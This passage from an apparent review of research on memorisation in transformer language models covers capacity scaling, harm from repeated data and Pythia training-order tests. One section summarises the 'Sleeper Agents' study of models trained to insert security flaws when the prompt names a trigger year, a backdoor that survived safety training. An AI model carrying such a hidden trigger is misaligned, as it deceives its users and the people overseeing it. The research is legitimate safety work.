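Larger capacity alone does not explain why a larger model should need fewer exposures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with data that contain no language. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits (zeros and ones), ranked them, and drew them for training with a probability proportional to 1/rank. This is a Zipf distribution, which also describes how often words occur in a language. In their longer runs, with about 51 million draws, the top sequence appeared about 4 million times, the thousandth about 4,000 times and the last about 40 times.

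They trained 12-layer and one-layer versions of the transformer, the design behind all the language models discussed here. A sequence counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. The models memorised the sequences roughly in order of rank, so the highest rank reached shows how many they had stored. That number was proportional to the number of parameters. A 12-layer model stored about one sequence per 100 parameters, or 1 bit per parameter, and a one-layer model stored about half as much.

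The number of presentations a sequence needed fell as its rank rose. Rare sequences come up later in training, so the model must have become better at memorising in the meantime. The size of the improvement follows from a short calculation. Let r(t) be the number of bits that a presentation adds at step t, and R(t) the running total of r up to that step. A sequence of rank k comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k, and the model has memorised it when R(t)/k, times a constant, reaches 100 bits. A sequence ten times rarer has to wait until R is ten times higher. If the number of presentations needed falls in proportion to k^(−α), the waiting time grows as k^(1−α), and therefore

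r(t) ∝ t^β, where β = α/(1 − α)

For the 12-layer models α was about 0.7, which makes β about 2.3, so each doubling of training time makes a presentation five times as effective. For the one-layer models α was about 0.85 and β about 5.7, which would mean a fifty-fold gain per doubling. β is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1, so the finding that the rate accelerates is much more reliable than any particular exponent. Within each design, models of all sizes followed the same curve, but the larger ones followed it further before levelling off.

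Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorisation. To test it, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, because the old sequences don't help to predict the new ones, but it then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after training on them once.

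The models probably carried over a method of telling sequences apart. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. After the switch, the one-layer models had forgotten the original sequences. When Nguyen and colleagues restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, the models could recall those sequences better than chance. The feed-forward layers therefore seem to hold the memories, while the attention layers learn a general way of identifying a sequence from its opening bits. Models with attention switched off never learned to memorise. The researchers think larger models memorise faster because they have more attention heads, the units that do this identifying, and can pass on more information about each sequence.

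### Why the capacity figures differ

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is several times that of Nguyen and colleagues, although both groups used random data and found that capacity grows linearly with model size. Much of the gap probably comes from the amount of training. The 6.86-million-parameter model of Morris and colleagues had been trained on each sequence about 57,000 times by the time it reached capacity. Many of the sequences in the Zipf experiment appeared fewer than a hundred times, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, more exposure also raised the measured capacity, from 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact to 2 bits after 1,000.

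The two studies also count differently. Morris and colleagues added up every fraction of a bit, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as 100 bits if the model got at least 90% of it right, and as zero otherwise. This threshold can understate the total, because a model that gets 80% of a sequence's bits right holds at least 28 bits of information about it, which are counted as zero. It can also overstate the total, because a model at exactly 90% accuracy may hold as few as 53 bits about a sequence that is counted as 100. Nguyen and colleagues add that their estimates may depend on the learning rate and the sequence length, and they did not tune the learning rate for each model size. So 3.6 bits per parameter is the better estimate of what a model can hold after very long training, and a figure near 1 is more realistic for text that occurs a hundred times.

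Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear relation itself. They trained one-layer models on random facts, each pairing a subject and a relation with an object (Paris, capital of, France), and looked for the narrowest model that got every fact right. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the minimum width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a statistical test rejected the alternatives they tried. Such a model has about 12 × width² attention and feed-forward weights, so the number of these weights grew far more slowly than the number of facts.

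This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to, because the models also had an embedding table that grew with the dataset. The table stores a separate set of values for every entity and relation. Random facts can't be compressed, so as their number rises, the table has to hold more and more of the information. Capacity could therefore still be linear in the total number of parameters. Basareh and colleagues attribute the linear results of earlier studies to short training and poorly tuned settings. Short training probably doesn't explain the random-token results, since those experiments used 57,000 exposures and Basareh and colleagues limited their own to 40,000. Their work does show that a model's shape matters as well as its size. At a fixed width of 8, adding layers increased the number of facts stored less than proportionally.

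### Two phases in memorising a random string

The memorisation of a single string can look abrupt, even though totals for whole datasets rise smoothly. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models on one random string of up to 1,024 letters for 100 passes. Accuracy rose quickly to the level of random guessing, stayed there for a while, and then climbed slowly towards 100%.

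The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model left the plateau after about eight passes. Until then, it was learning which letters occur in the string. Its predictions narrowed from tens of thousands of possible tokens to the right alphabet, but within that alphabet they were as uncertain as possible. The model then began to learn which letter belongs in which position, in no particular order. Speicher and colleagues call these the guessing phase and the memorisation phase. Accuracy alone does not reveal the large changes in the model's probabilities during the plateau.

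Models took longer to memorise strings from small alphabets, even though these strings are easier to guess and contain less information. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a two-letter string, which contains 1,024 bits, and 4% on a 26-letter string, which contains about 4,800. The models memorised the 26-letter string sooner, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had not finished memorising the two-letter string after 100 passes. A string from a 26-letter alphabet with one letter heavily over-represented behaved like one from a small alphabet, so the number of letters was not the cause. Speicher and colleagues have no firm explanation. One possibility is that the same short runs recur constantly in a two-letter string with different continuations, so the model needs a longer stretch of preceding text to predict the next letter.

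The guessing phase also does not always occur. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model skipped it for strings of Latin letters because it could infer the alphabet from about 100 tokens of the string itself. Otherwise, these much larger models behaved like the small transformers of Nguyen and colleagues. Within a family, larger models tended to memorise faster, and a model that had already memorised several strings memorised the next one faster and forgot less of the earlier ones.

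### Harm from repeated data at particular sizes

Memorisation can also harm a model's other abilities, and this effect sets in at particular model sizes. Hernandez and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens. In most runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were repeats of a small subset. The harm was slight when a larger subset was repeated a few times or a tiny one very many times, but severe in between. When 0.1% of the data occurred 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did little better on new text than a normal model with 340 million parameters.

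They explain this as a trade-off. A model of 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 and one of half that size about 2.2, while text that the model has fully memorised has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorising the repeated tenth costs the larger model half of its effective size. Its average loss over the training data is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though predictions on all other text get worse. They get much worse only if the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity.

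As a result, the model size at which repeated data starts to hurt performance depends on the number of repeats. With about 1,200 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times as large, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times as large. With about 120 repeats, performance was normal up to 100 million parameters, and the dip was centred near 1 billion. A developer who had tested only small models on the data with 120 repeats would have found no problem. Repetition also harmed some abilities more than others. With 3% repeated data, the loss on new text rose only as much as if the model were 1.15 times smaller, but the model's ability to copy a paragraph from earlier in the prompt fell as if it were three times smaller.

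All of those models trained on the same number of tokens, which is far too many for the small ones by current standards. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths in proportion to size, around a standard of 20 tokens per parameter. They again found the most harm at intermediate numbers of repeats. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for a model of 34 million parameters, and about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for one of 344 million. Their fitted law is

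worst number of repeats = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × (parameters)^(−0.96)

The law gives about 6 repeats for a 10-billion-parameter model and less than 1 for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is impossible. The researchers accept that the law must fail somewhere above the sizes they tested. In their own fit, the most damaging amount of repeated data grows slightly more slowly than compute (an exponent of 0.93), although they claim it grows faster.

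At its worst, repetition raised the loss of the 344-million-parameter model by only about 3%, but a run without repeats would have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. The share of compute wasted grew from 19% in the smallest model to 33% in the largest. These percentages are approximate because the conversion from loss to compute uses a curve with three constants fitted to six points. The finding that harm peaks at an intermediate number of repeats is more reliable.

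It is not clear that the memorised text fills the models' capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the most damaging subset would take up about 10% of capacity in the 800-million-parameter model of Hernandez and colleagues and less than 2% in the 344-million-parameter model. If models can store only about 1 bit per parameter when text is repeated that many times, the shares are 36% and 6%. The capacity explanation is therefore plausible for the older experiment but weak for the newer one. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, which suggests a more general conflict between fitting the repeats and predicting everything else.

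Even the question of what counts as a repeat may depend on the size of the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared the parameter updates that a document and its translation would cause. In weak models the two updates had little in common beyond what any two documents share, and in more capable models they pointed in increasingly similar directions. To a capable model, a translated page is therefore partly a duplicate. If a stream of n documents contains K distinct meanings, and ρ is the share of the variation in updates that comes from meaning rather than wording, they estimate that the stream is worth

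n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. With ten documents for each meaning, a model with ρ = 0.1 gets the value of about half the stream, and a model with ρ = 1 gets about an eleventh.

Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to test this directly, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Even with small pools, the small models followed the usual trend, but the larger ones fell increasingly behind it. Extrapolating from the small models would have overestimated the large ones' performance.

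### From random data to ordinary text

Although capacity grew linearly with model size in the controlled runs, a tenfold increase in parameters in the released model families multiplied the number of extractable sequences by only 1.3 to 2.3. A larger model can use its extra capacity for general patterns, or for partial memories that fail the exact-match test. The linear result also counts against the idea that memorisation flattens in the largest Pythia models because they have reached their maximum capacity. If capacity grows in proportion to size, the 12-billion-parameter model has over four times as much as the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Its lower learning rate, or a shortage of text repeated often enough to memorise, would explain the flattening better. However, the linear relation comes from models at least a hundred times smaller.

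Morris and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on extraction. When they trained models on small, fully deduplicated datasets, the models could complete every training sequence from a 32-token prompt. As the datasets grew, the share of sequences the models could complete fell until it matched the share for sequences they had never trained on, which means that every remaining success was a good guess. Models should therefore rarely reproduce text exactly if it occurs only once in a very large dataset. But real training data contain many repeats, and we cannot tell from the capacity figures alone which of them a model will memorise.

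The results on memorisation after one exposure carry over least well to ordinary language-model training. The random-sequence models were trained at a high learning rate on batches of 256 short sequences, so each sequence had a sizeable influence on its update. In Pythia's training, a 64-token passage is one part in 33,000 of a batch. Huang, Yang and Potts could recover about 12 tokens after one exposure, which is about 35 bits at 2.9 bits per token, compared with 100 bits for a random sequence. Nguyen and colleagues say that their models never had to divide their capacity between arbitrary sequences and the structure of a language, and that they do not know whether such structure would strengthen or weaken the effect.

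The results should apply best to nearly random text, such as passwords, private keys and phone numbers. Speicher and colleagues chose random strings partly for this reason, and their findings held when they placed the strings inside Wikipedia text.

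## The Pythia finding that memorised text is spread evenly through training

The controlled runs mostly varied how much text a model trained on and how often each text appeared, so they provide little evidence about the effect of timing. The best-known evidence on timing comes from the Pythia models, whose public data order lets researchers look up the step at which each sequence appeared. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model memorises more of the text it sees later and concluded that order has little effect, but their plot supports a weaker conclusion.

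### The 2023 experiment

The hypothesis came from several of the researchers' view that a transformer adds new information to its internal representations and then keeps reworking all of it together into something more useful. The model would have had less time to rework recent training text, so it should reproduce more of that text word for word. If this were right, developers could reduce the memorisation of sensitive text by choosing where in training to put it.

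To check this, they ran the exact test on the opening of every sequence that the finished 12-billion-parameter model had trained on, with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. They used only the openings to keep other differences between passages from affecting the result. They did not try other lengths because testing every reasonable combination would have taken about as much compute as retraining all the models.

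Biderman and colleagues then split the sequences, in training order, into batches of 512 and counted the extractable ones in each batch. There were two such batches for each of the 143,000 training steps, or about 286,000 in all. If order has no effect, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. They found that a Poisson distribution fitted the counts "extremely well" for both the standard model and the one trained on deduplicated data. Other batch sizes gave similar results.

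The researchers inferred from the fit that memorised sequences are no denser towards the beginning or end of training, and that each stretch between two checkpoints contains roughly the same number of them. In the first release of the models, the learning rate of the 12-billion-parameter model fell to zero by the end of training, whereas in the second it fell only to a tenth of its peak. They repeated all their analyses on the second release and found no significant change.

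### How the Poisson comparison works

Suppose that every sequence has the same small chance p of becoming extractable, whatever its position and whatever happens to its neighbours. A batch of 512 then contains λ = 512 × p extractable sequences on average, and the probability that it contains exactly n is very close to

P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This is the Poisson distribution. If the average is 5 (an assumed figure), 0.7% of batches contain no extractable sequences, 17.5% contain exactly five, and 1.4% contain more than ten.

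A Poisson process is a series of independent events that occur at a constant average rate, usually over time, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter beside a long-lived radioactive source. In the Pythia experiment, each extractable sequence is an event, and its position in training takes the place of time.

Biderman and colleagues used a quantile-quantile plot to compare the observed counts with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean. A quantile is the value that a given share of the data does not exceed, so the median is the 50% quantile. Each point on the plot shows a quantile of the Poisson distribution on one axis and the same quantile of the observed counts on the other. If the two distributions are the same, all the points lie on the diagonal.

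For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, the median is 5, the 90% quantile is 8 and the 99% quantile is 11. If memorised sequences came in clumps, the fullest batches would hold more than the Poisson distribution predicts. The observed 99% quantile might be 16, and its point would lie well above the diagonal. Because the counts are whole numbers, thousands of batches fall on the same point, so the published plot uses colour and dot size to show how many.

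### Why the plot would miss a trend

The plot has no axis for time. Sorting the counts discards the order of the batches, whose effect the experiment was meant to test. If the batches had run in order from the fewest memorised sequences to the most, position would have had the largest effect that these counts allow, and the plot would look exactly the same. This objection and the calculations that follow do not come from *Pythia*.

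A change in the rate can affect the plot only indirectly, by making the counts more spread out. In a Poisson distribution the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If the rate itself changes during training, then

variance of the counts = average rate + variance of the rate

Suppose the rate rises steadily from 4.5 extractable sequences per batch at the start of training to 5.5 at the end. The average is still 5. The rate's variance is 1/12, or 0.083, which raises the variance of the counts from 5 to 5.083, only 1.017 times the mean. Yet the second half of training contains 71,500 more memorised sequences than the first. If the rate were constant, the difference between the halves would have a standard deviation of √1,430,000, or about 1,196, so this gap is about 60 standard deviations.

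The table compares this case with a constant rate and with a much steeper rise, from 3 to 7 per batch. All the figures are theoretical.

| | Constant rate of 5 | Rise from 4.5 to 5.5 | Rise from 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median count | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% quantile | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 99% quantile | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 99.9% quantile | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Variance divided by mean | 1.000 | 1.017 | 1.267 |
| Memorised sequences, first half | 715,000 | 679,250 | 572,000 |
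| Memorised sequences, second half | 715,000 | 750,750 | 858,000 |

With the gentler rise, all four quantiles match those for a constant rate, so the plot would look the same. Even when the rate more than doubles over training, the two highest quantiles move by only one. Calculating the variance could reveal the gentler rise, because with 286,000 batches a constant rate should give a variance-to-mean ratio within about 0.003 of 1. But a high ratio could equally come from memorised sequences clumping together at random points, so it would not show that position was the cause.

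The good fit rules out some large effects. For example, if the finished model had memorised text only from the second half of training, half of the batches would contain no extractable sequences, and the plot would be far from a straight line. But the good fit is compatible with an increase of about 20% in memorisation from the start of training to the end. Comparing the number of memorised sequences at different positions would address this problem, and later tests that take position into account do detect an effect of order.

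Timing could still matter even if memorised text were spread perfectly evenly through training, because opposite effects could cancel out. Lesci and colleagues found that training on a text has a stronger immediate effect early in training than late. They attribute this to the higher learning rate, which also makes early updates overwrite more of what the model learned before. The balance of these effects in the finished model would depend on the learning-rate schedule, so a result from one schedule might not apply to another.

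### Texts that appear more than once

The experiment assigns each sequence one position in training, but most of the sequences that the Pythia models can reproduce have copies at several positions. Prashanth and colleagues call this kind of memorisation "recitation".

Repetition can hide an effect of training order. Suppose six copies of a text are scattered at random through training, and the copy being tested falls in the first quarter. The chance that at least one of the other five falls in the last quarter is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. With 20 copies, it is 99.6%. So even if a model kept only what it saw in the last quarter of training, it would still reproduce nearly all the 20-copy texts, and in the experiment they would appear to be spread almost evenly through training.

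Repeats may also matter because they restore what the model would otherwise lose. Eichin and colleagues took saved checkpoints of several Pythia models, simulated the parameter update that a batch of other training text would cause, and measured whether it made the model better or worse at predicting a given sequence. In the 1-billion-parameter model, these updates improved prediction of recited sequences at first, but from step 256 onwards they increasingly worsened it. For memorised sequences with five copies or fewer, the average effect was close to zero for most of training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that common texts need repetition because the rest of training constantly overwrites them, while other updates hardly affect rare memorised texts.

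The samples are small and the updates are simulated, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, it should matter little when the model sees any one copy of a common text, as long as more copies follow. This also fits the summary of later findings in *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics. According to that summary, models progressively forget earlier data unless they are trained on it again.

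Neither run isolates the effect of a text's position in training, because texts can recur in both. The standard run has no second pass, but its data contain more near-duplicate documents. Deduplication reduces this repetition, but the deduplicated run includes a partial second pass, in which the model saw about 93 billion of its 207 billion tokens again. This pass takes up the last 31% of training, so a text that came up near the beginning may have come up again near the end.

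The second pass through the data also makes other evidence harder to interpret. Prashanth and colleagues followed the deduplicated 12-billion-parameter model through its checkpoints and found that the number of memorised sequences grew more slowly than the amount of training. They took this as evidence that models do not accumulate memorised text at a uniform rate. But this model was trained on no new text after the first 207 billion tokens, which may account for part of the slowdown. They also found that recitation's share of the total shrank during training, while the share of rarer text grew. If the total had grown only through repeated exposure to common text, recitation's share should have risen.

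### The advice to place sensitive text early

Biderman and colleagues concluded that, if position makes no difference, a developer cannot stop a model from memorising a text by moving that text to the beginning or end of training. They still advised developers who are especially worried about certain texts to put them at the beginning, so that the developers can test the partly trained model on those texts and stop the run if it has memorised them.

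A follow-up study tested whether such a warning would be reliable. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization*, Biderman and colleagues took the first 23 million sequences in the training data, about 16% of the total, and compared what the 12-billion-parameter model could reproduce just after seeing them with what it could reproduce at the end. The early checkpoint had memorised only 50% of the sequences that the finished model would memorise. Of those it had memorised, 92% were still extractable at the end. (An earlier draft had reported a substantially higher figure than 50%, because of an error in the analysis code.)

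Memorisation at this checkpoint is therefore a good reason to expect it in the finished model, but its absence is only weak evidence that the finished model won't memorise the passage. If a developer placed 100 sensitive passages at the start of training and the finished model memorised them all, a test at this checkpoint would detect about 50. That may be enough to tell whether the model will memorise anything from a large collection of medical records, but not whether it will memorise a particular password.

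A text's position in training is also a poor guide to when the model memorises it. Of these 23 million sequences, the early checkpoint had memorised only half of those that the finished model had memorised, and 8% of the checkpoint's memorised sequences were later lost. The total memorised must therefore have grown by about 84%, all after the model had trained on these sequences. Later copies are one likely reason. Another is that a better model can predict more of a passage from general knowledge, so it needs to store less about it.

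The advice assumes that early placement does not change what the model memorises. The *Hubble* runs suggest that it does, because the finished model had not memorised texts it saw only early in training. Early placement may therefore protect a text better than Biderman and colleagues expected, provided that no copies appear later.

### The "Sleeper Agents" debate

The Pythia result soon became part of a broader argument about whether the order of training data matters. In early 2024 the AI company Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a paper in which researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived the ordinary safety training that followed.

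One critic argued that the result was less surprising than it looked. If the developers had mixed the two kinds of training, everyone would have expected the model to behave differently depending on the year. Doing one after the other had much the same result, so in the critic's view the paper mainly showed that order does not matter much. In a forum discussion, one of the paper's researchers replied that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) can be redescribed as a choice of data order. He argued that because fine-tuning clearly changes how models behave, it was significant that the later training had failed to displace the earlier behaviour in this case.

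A commenter who sided with the critic then cited the Pythia experiment. The commenter wrote that a model can see a document very early in training and recite it hundreds of billions of words later, no less often than a document it has just seen. The commenter argued that this is hard to explain if data order matters a lot in general. The commenter acknowledged a contrary result, in which a model of 110 million parameters gradually forgot sequences of random tokens, but considered that setting much more artificial.

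This goes beyond what the Pythia experiment showed. The plot cannot show how a document's position in training affects its chance of surviving, so it cannot establish that early documents are "no less" likely to survive. The experiment also did not establish that the model had seen the recited documents only once, since most memorised sequences have many copies in the training data.

The same commenter also made a stronger suggestion, that order should matter more when parts of the data contradict each other. If some examples teach a model to follow A with B, and others teach it to follow A with C, whichever came last may have an advantage. If the later examples instead teach it to follow C with D, there is no particular reason for them to make it forget that B follows A. On this view, the text of a software licence could survive long stretches of unrelated training, while training that rewards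 the opposite could quickly override a habit such as refusing dangerous requests. The commenter knew of no clean experiment on this, but *Pythia* itself contains something close to one.

### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues tested how the pronouns in training data affect gender bias. They took deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7%, from a checkpoint. They kept the text and its order the same, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did the same for the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

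They used two tests of bias. In WinoBias, a model reads a sentence with two occupations and a pronoun, such as one about a mover and a librarian, and chooses which of two pronouns can refer to one of the occupations. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. In CrowS-Pairs, the model reads two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped version.

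The swap lowered the WinoBias score at every model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, although they had started with more. The scores fluctuated considerably during training, and the researchers left open whether this reflected real changes or an unreliable test. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage barely declined.

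A model's WinoBias score can fall without the model becoming less prejudiced. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female answers, a model that always chose the feminine pronoun would score exactly 0.5, the same as an unbiased model. The result is still relevant to training order, because changing a small part of the data late in training altered which pronouns the models predicted.

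The size of the change is hard to explain if early and late text affect a model equally. Suppose the original text refers to plumbers as "he" 80% of the time. Changing "he" to "she" in 7% of the text lowers the overall share to about 74%, so a model that learned equally from all its data would still strongly predict "he". The result is more striking because the updates were very small by then. The last 7% of steps in Pythia's schedule account for only about 1.3% of the learning rate summed over training.

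This is good evidence that recent text can have a disproportionate influence on a model's general behaviour. It is only indirect evidence about memorisation, because a model learns a preference for one pronoun from a vast number of sentences, while an extractable passage is one particular string of words. The experiment also lacks the most informative comparison, a model trained on text whose pronouns were made feminine only in the first 7% of training. The computing time required is a likely reason. Based on the total for the full run, repeating the end of the 6.9-billion-parameter run took roughly 2,300 hours of processor time, whereas changing the beginning would have meant repeating all 33,500.

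## Statistical tests that detect training order in finished models

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so chance decides whether a passage comes early or late. This gives researchers a natural experiment without retraining a model. If the finished model gives the late passages higher probabilities on average, training must have caused the difference.

### Matching a model to its training order

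Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to settle disputes about where a model came from. Suppose a developer releases a model and suspects that another company has fine-tuned it and is offering it under a new name. If the suspicion is right, the probabilities from the second model should still correlate with the order of the first model's training data. If the company trained its model independently, they should not, because nothing in its training depended on that shuffle. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written over, with the old writing still faintly visible.)

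The developer randomly samples passages, typically 64 tokens long, from the training data and notes the training step at which each appeared. Each passage's score is its log-probability under the suspect model minus its log-probability under a reference model, much as in the work of Morris and colleagues. Some passages are far more predictable than others, and without the subtraction this variation would hide any effect of training order. Ideally, the reference model is trained on the same data in a different order.

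The last step is to rank the passages by score and by position and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this high if the suspect model has no connection with the shuffle. In that case every order of the passages was equally likely, so the calculation needs no assumptions about the text. Five passages, for example, have 120 possible orders. If their scores rise exactly in training order, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008, because no other order fits as well. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula instead of working through the orders.

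The test's result depends strongly on the choice of reference model. On 20 million tokens, testing the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model without a reference gave a p-value of 0.21, which is not statistically significant. The p-value fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard Pythia model of the same size.

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 41 models derived from Pythia or OLMo, most of them fine-tuned by other people. They report p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, although their detailed results show seven exceptions. Four of the seven derive from Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of those four, raising their loss on the original training data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Six unrelated models, including a Pythia model trained with a different shuffle, all had p-values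 above 0.1, as expected.

The test also exposed a labelling error. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model published as "deduplicated" showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data (p = 0.91) but a clear one with the order of the standard data (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Anyone who used that model to study the effect of training position would have looked up the wrong positions.

### How small the effect is

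The correlations themselves are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. They are significant because the samples are so large. For a small correlation r and a sample of n passages, the distance from zero in standard errors is roughly

r × √n

With r = 0.01, a sample of 100 passages gives a distance of 0.1, which is indistinguishable from chance. A million passages give a distance of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, while the correlation measures the size of the effect. When r is 0.01, the later of two randomly chosen passages has the higher score about 50.3% of the time.

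The p-values for the standard Pythia models come from samples of 100,000 passages, so the formula can be run backwards to estimate the correlation at each size:

| Parameters | p-value | Implied correlation | How often the later of two passages scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 10⁻²³ | 0.03 | 51% |
| 2.8 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.05 | 52% |
| 6.9 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 0.08 | 53% |
| 12 billion | 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.09 | 53% |

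The effect of order therefore seems to grow with model size, as expected if larger models retain more of each passage. But even in the largest model, a passage's position in the training order is almost useless for predicting how well the model has memorised it.

The effect also lasts. In the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter run, the order of text from the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after 70,000 more steps (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). The order of one OLMo model's first pass through its data was still detectable after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. In that case, it took 256 million tokens of test passages to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

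Later text may not always leave a stronger trace. The deduplicated 12-billion-parameter Pythia model went through part of its data a second time, in a new order. The order of the first pass was much easier to detect in the finished model than the order of the second, with implied correlations of about 0.10 and 0.03. This is probably because the second pass was less than half as long and used a low learning rate, so its first and last passages had more similar training histories. For OLMo, the second pass gave the stronger signal. The test detects the combined effect of position, learning rate and subsequent training, and a single run is not enough to separate them.

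### Difference-in-differences

Lesci and colleagues compare changes in log-probability between texts the model has trained on and held-out texts, which gives a result that is easier to interpret than a correlation between ranks. This method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics, where researchers use it to evaluate policies that took effect in some places and not others. An invented example with sequences of 2,048 tokens shows the calculation:

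| Average log-probability | Just before training on the group | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | −5,200 | −5,080 | +120 |
| Held-out texts | −5,150 | −5,060 | +90 |

The model improved by 90 on texts it had never trained on, because it got better at language in general. It improved by 120 on the group it had trained on, so memorisation accounts for the extra 30. The group was harder to predict from the start, so comparing the two sets only at the later checkpoint would have given −20, which would look as if training on the group had made the model worse at predicting it.

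The method assumes that the model's predictions for both sets would have improved by the same amount if it had not been trained on the group, which random shuffling makes plausible. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Duplicates would violate this second assumption, because the model could have memorised an earlier copy. This is one reason to use the deduplicated Pythia models.

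Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences from every 1,000 training steps, plus 2,000 held-out sequences, and computed the log-probability of each one at 96 checkpoints. The resulting table, which they call the memorisation profile, has a row for each group of texts and a column for each checkpoint. Each row shows how memorisation of one group changes as training continues. The diagonal shows the immediate effect of training on each group, and the last column shows how much memorisation remains at the end of the first pass.

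The immediate effect is strongest early in training, but the last column shows a recency effect. The final groups are the most memorised, and for many earlier groups the estimate is no longer distinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues did not test their learning-rate explanation by changing the rate. Because the rate falls as training advances within one run, the effects of learning rate and position are hard to tell apart.

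Larger models memorised more and kept more of it. The method detected no lasting memorisation in the 70-million-parameter model. The larger Pythia models were trained with lower learning rates. This probably doesn't explain their stronger memorisation, since a lower rate should weaken the immediate effect, but it may explain some of the persistence.

On average, memorisation of a group fell for about 25,000 steps after the model trained on it and then levelled off. Lesci and colleagues conclude that developers should place text they do not want memorised in earlier batches. If the levelling-off were complete, a text would be memorised equally well whether the model saw it 30,000 or 90,000 steps before the end of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues' results suggest that small differences persist for much longer. The two findings are compatible because an average over 100 sequences is too noisy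 to show differences that take tens of thousands of passages to detect.

Lesci and colleagues published their paper at ACL, a peer-reviewed conference on language technology. Its main limits are that each group's sample is small and that it tests only one model family. The correlation test covers a second family and much larger samples, and its p-values follow from the shuffle of the training data. Together, the two results leave little doubt that a text's position in the training order affects its probability in the finished model.

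### Comparisons without random positions

Two studies of OLMo models address the same question by measuring exact reproduction. Neither compares passages that a shuffle placed at different positions in the same training run.

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026), a short paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, follows the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its training and reports a strong recency bias. Text introduced in the cooldown, a short final stage in which the learning rate falls, became significantly more extractable than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times. Extractability is the measure of memorisation that matters most for privacy and copyright. But the cooldown also differs from the main stage in its data and learning rate, and some kinds of text are easier to reproduce than others,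 so part of the gap may come from the choice of text.

Leybzon's (2024) master's thesis at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models memorise more of their data early in training. Leybzon took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents from OLMo's training data and ran the exact test, with 32-token prompts and continuations, on 112 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. The finished model reproduced 26,423 of the passages, or 2.2%. Half of these first became extractable within the first 6% of training. Leybzon tentatively advises developers to keep sensitive text away from both the beginning and the end of training.

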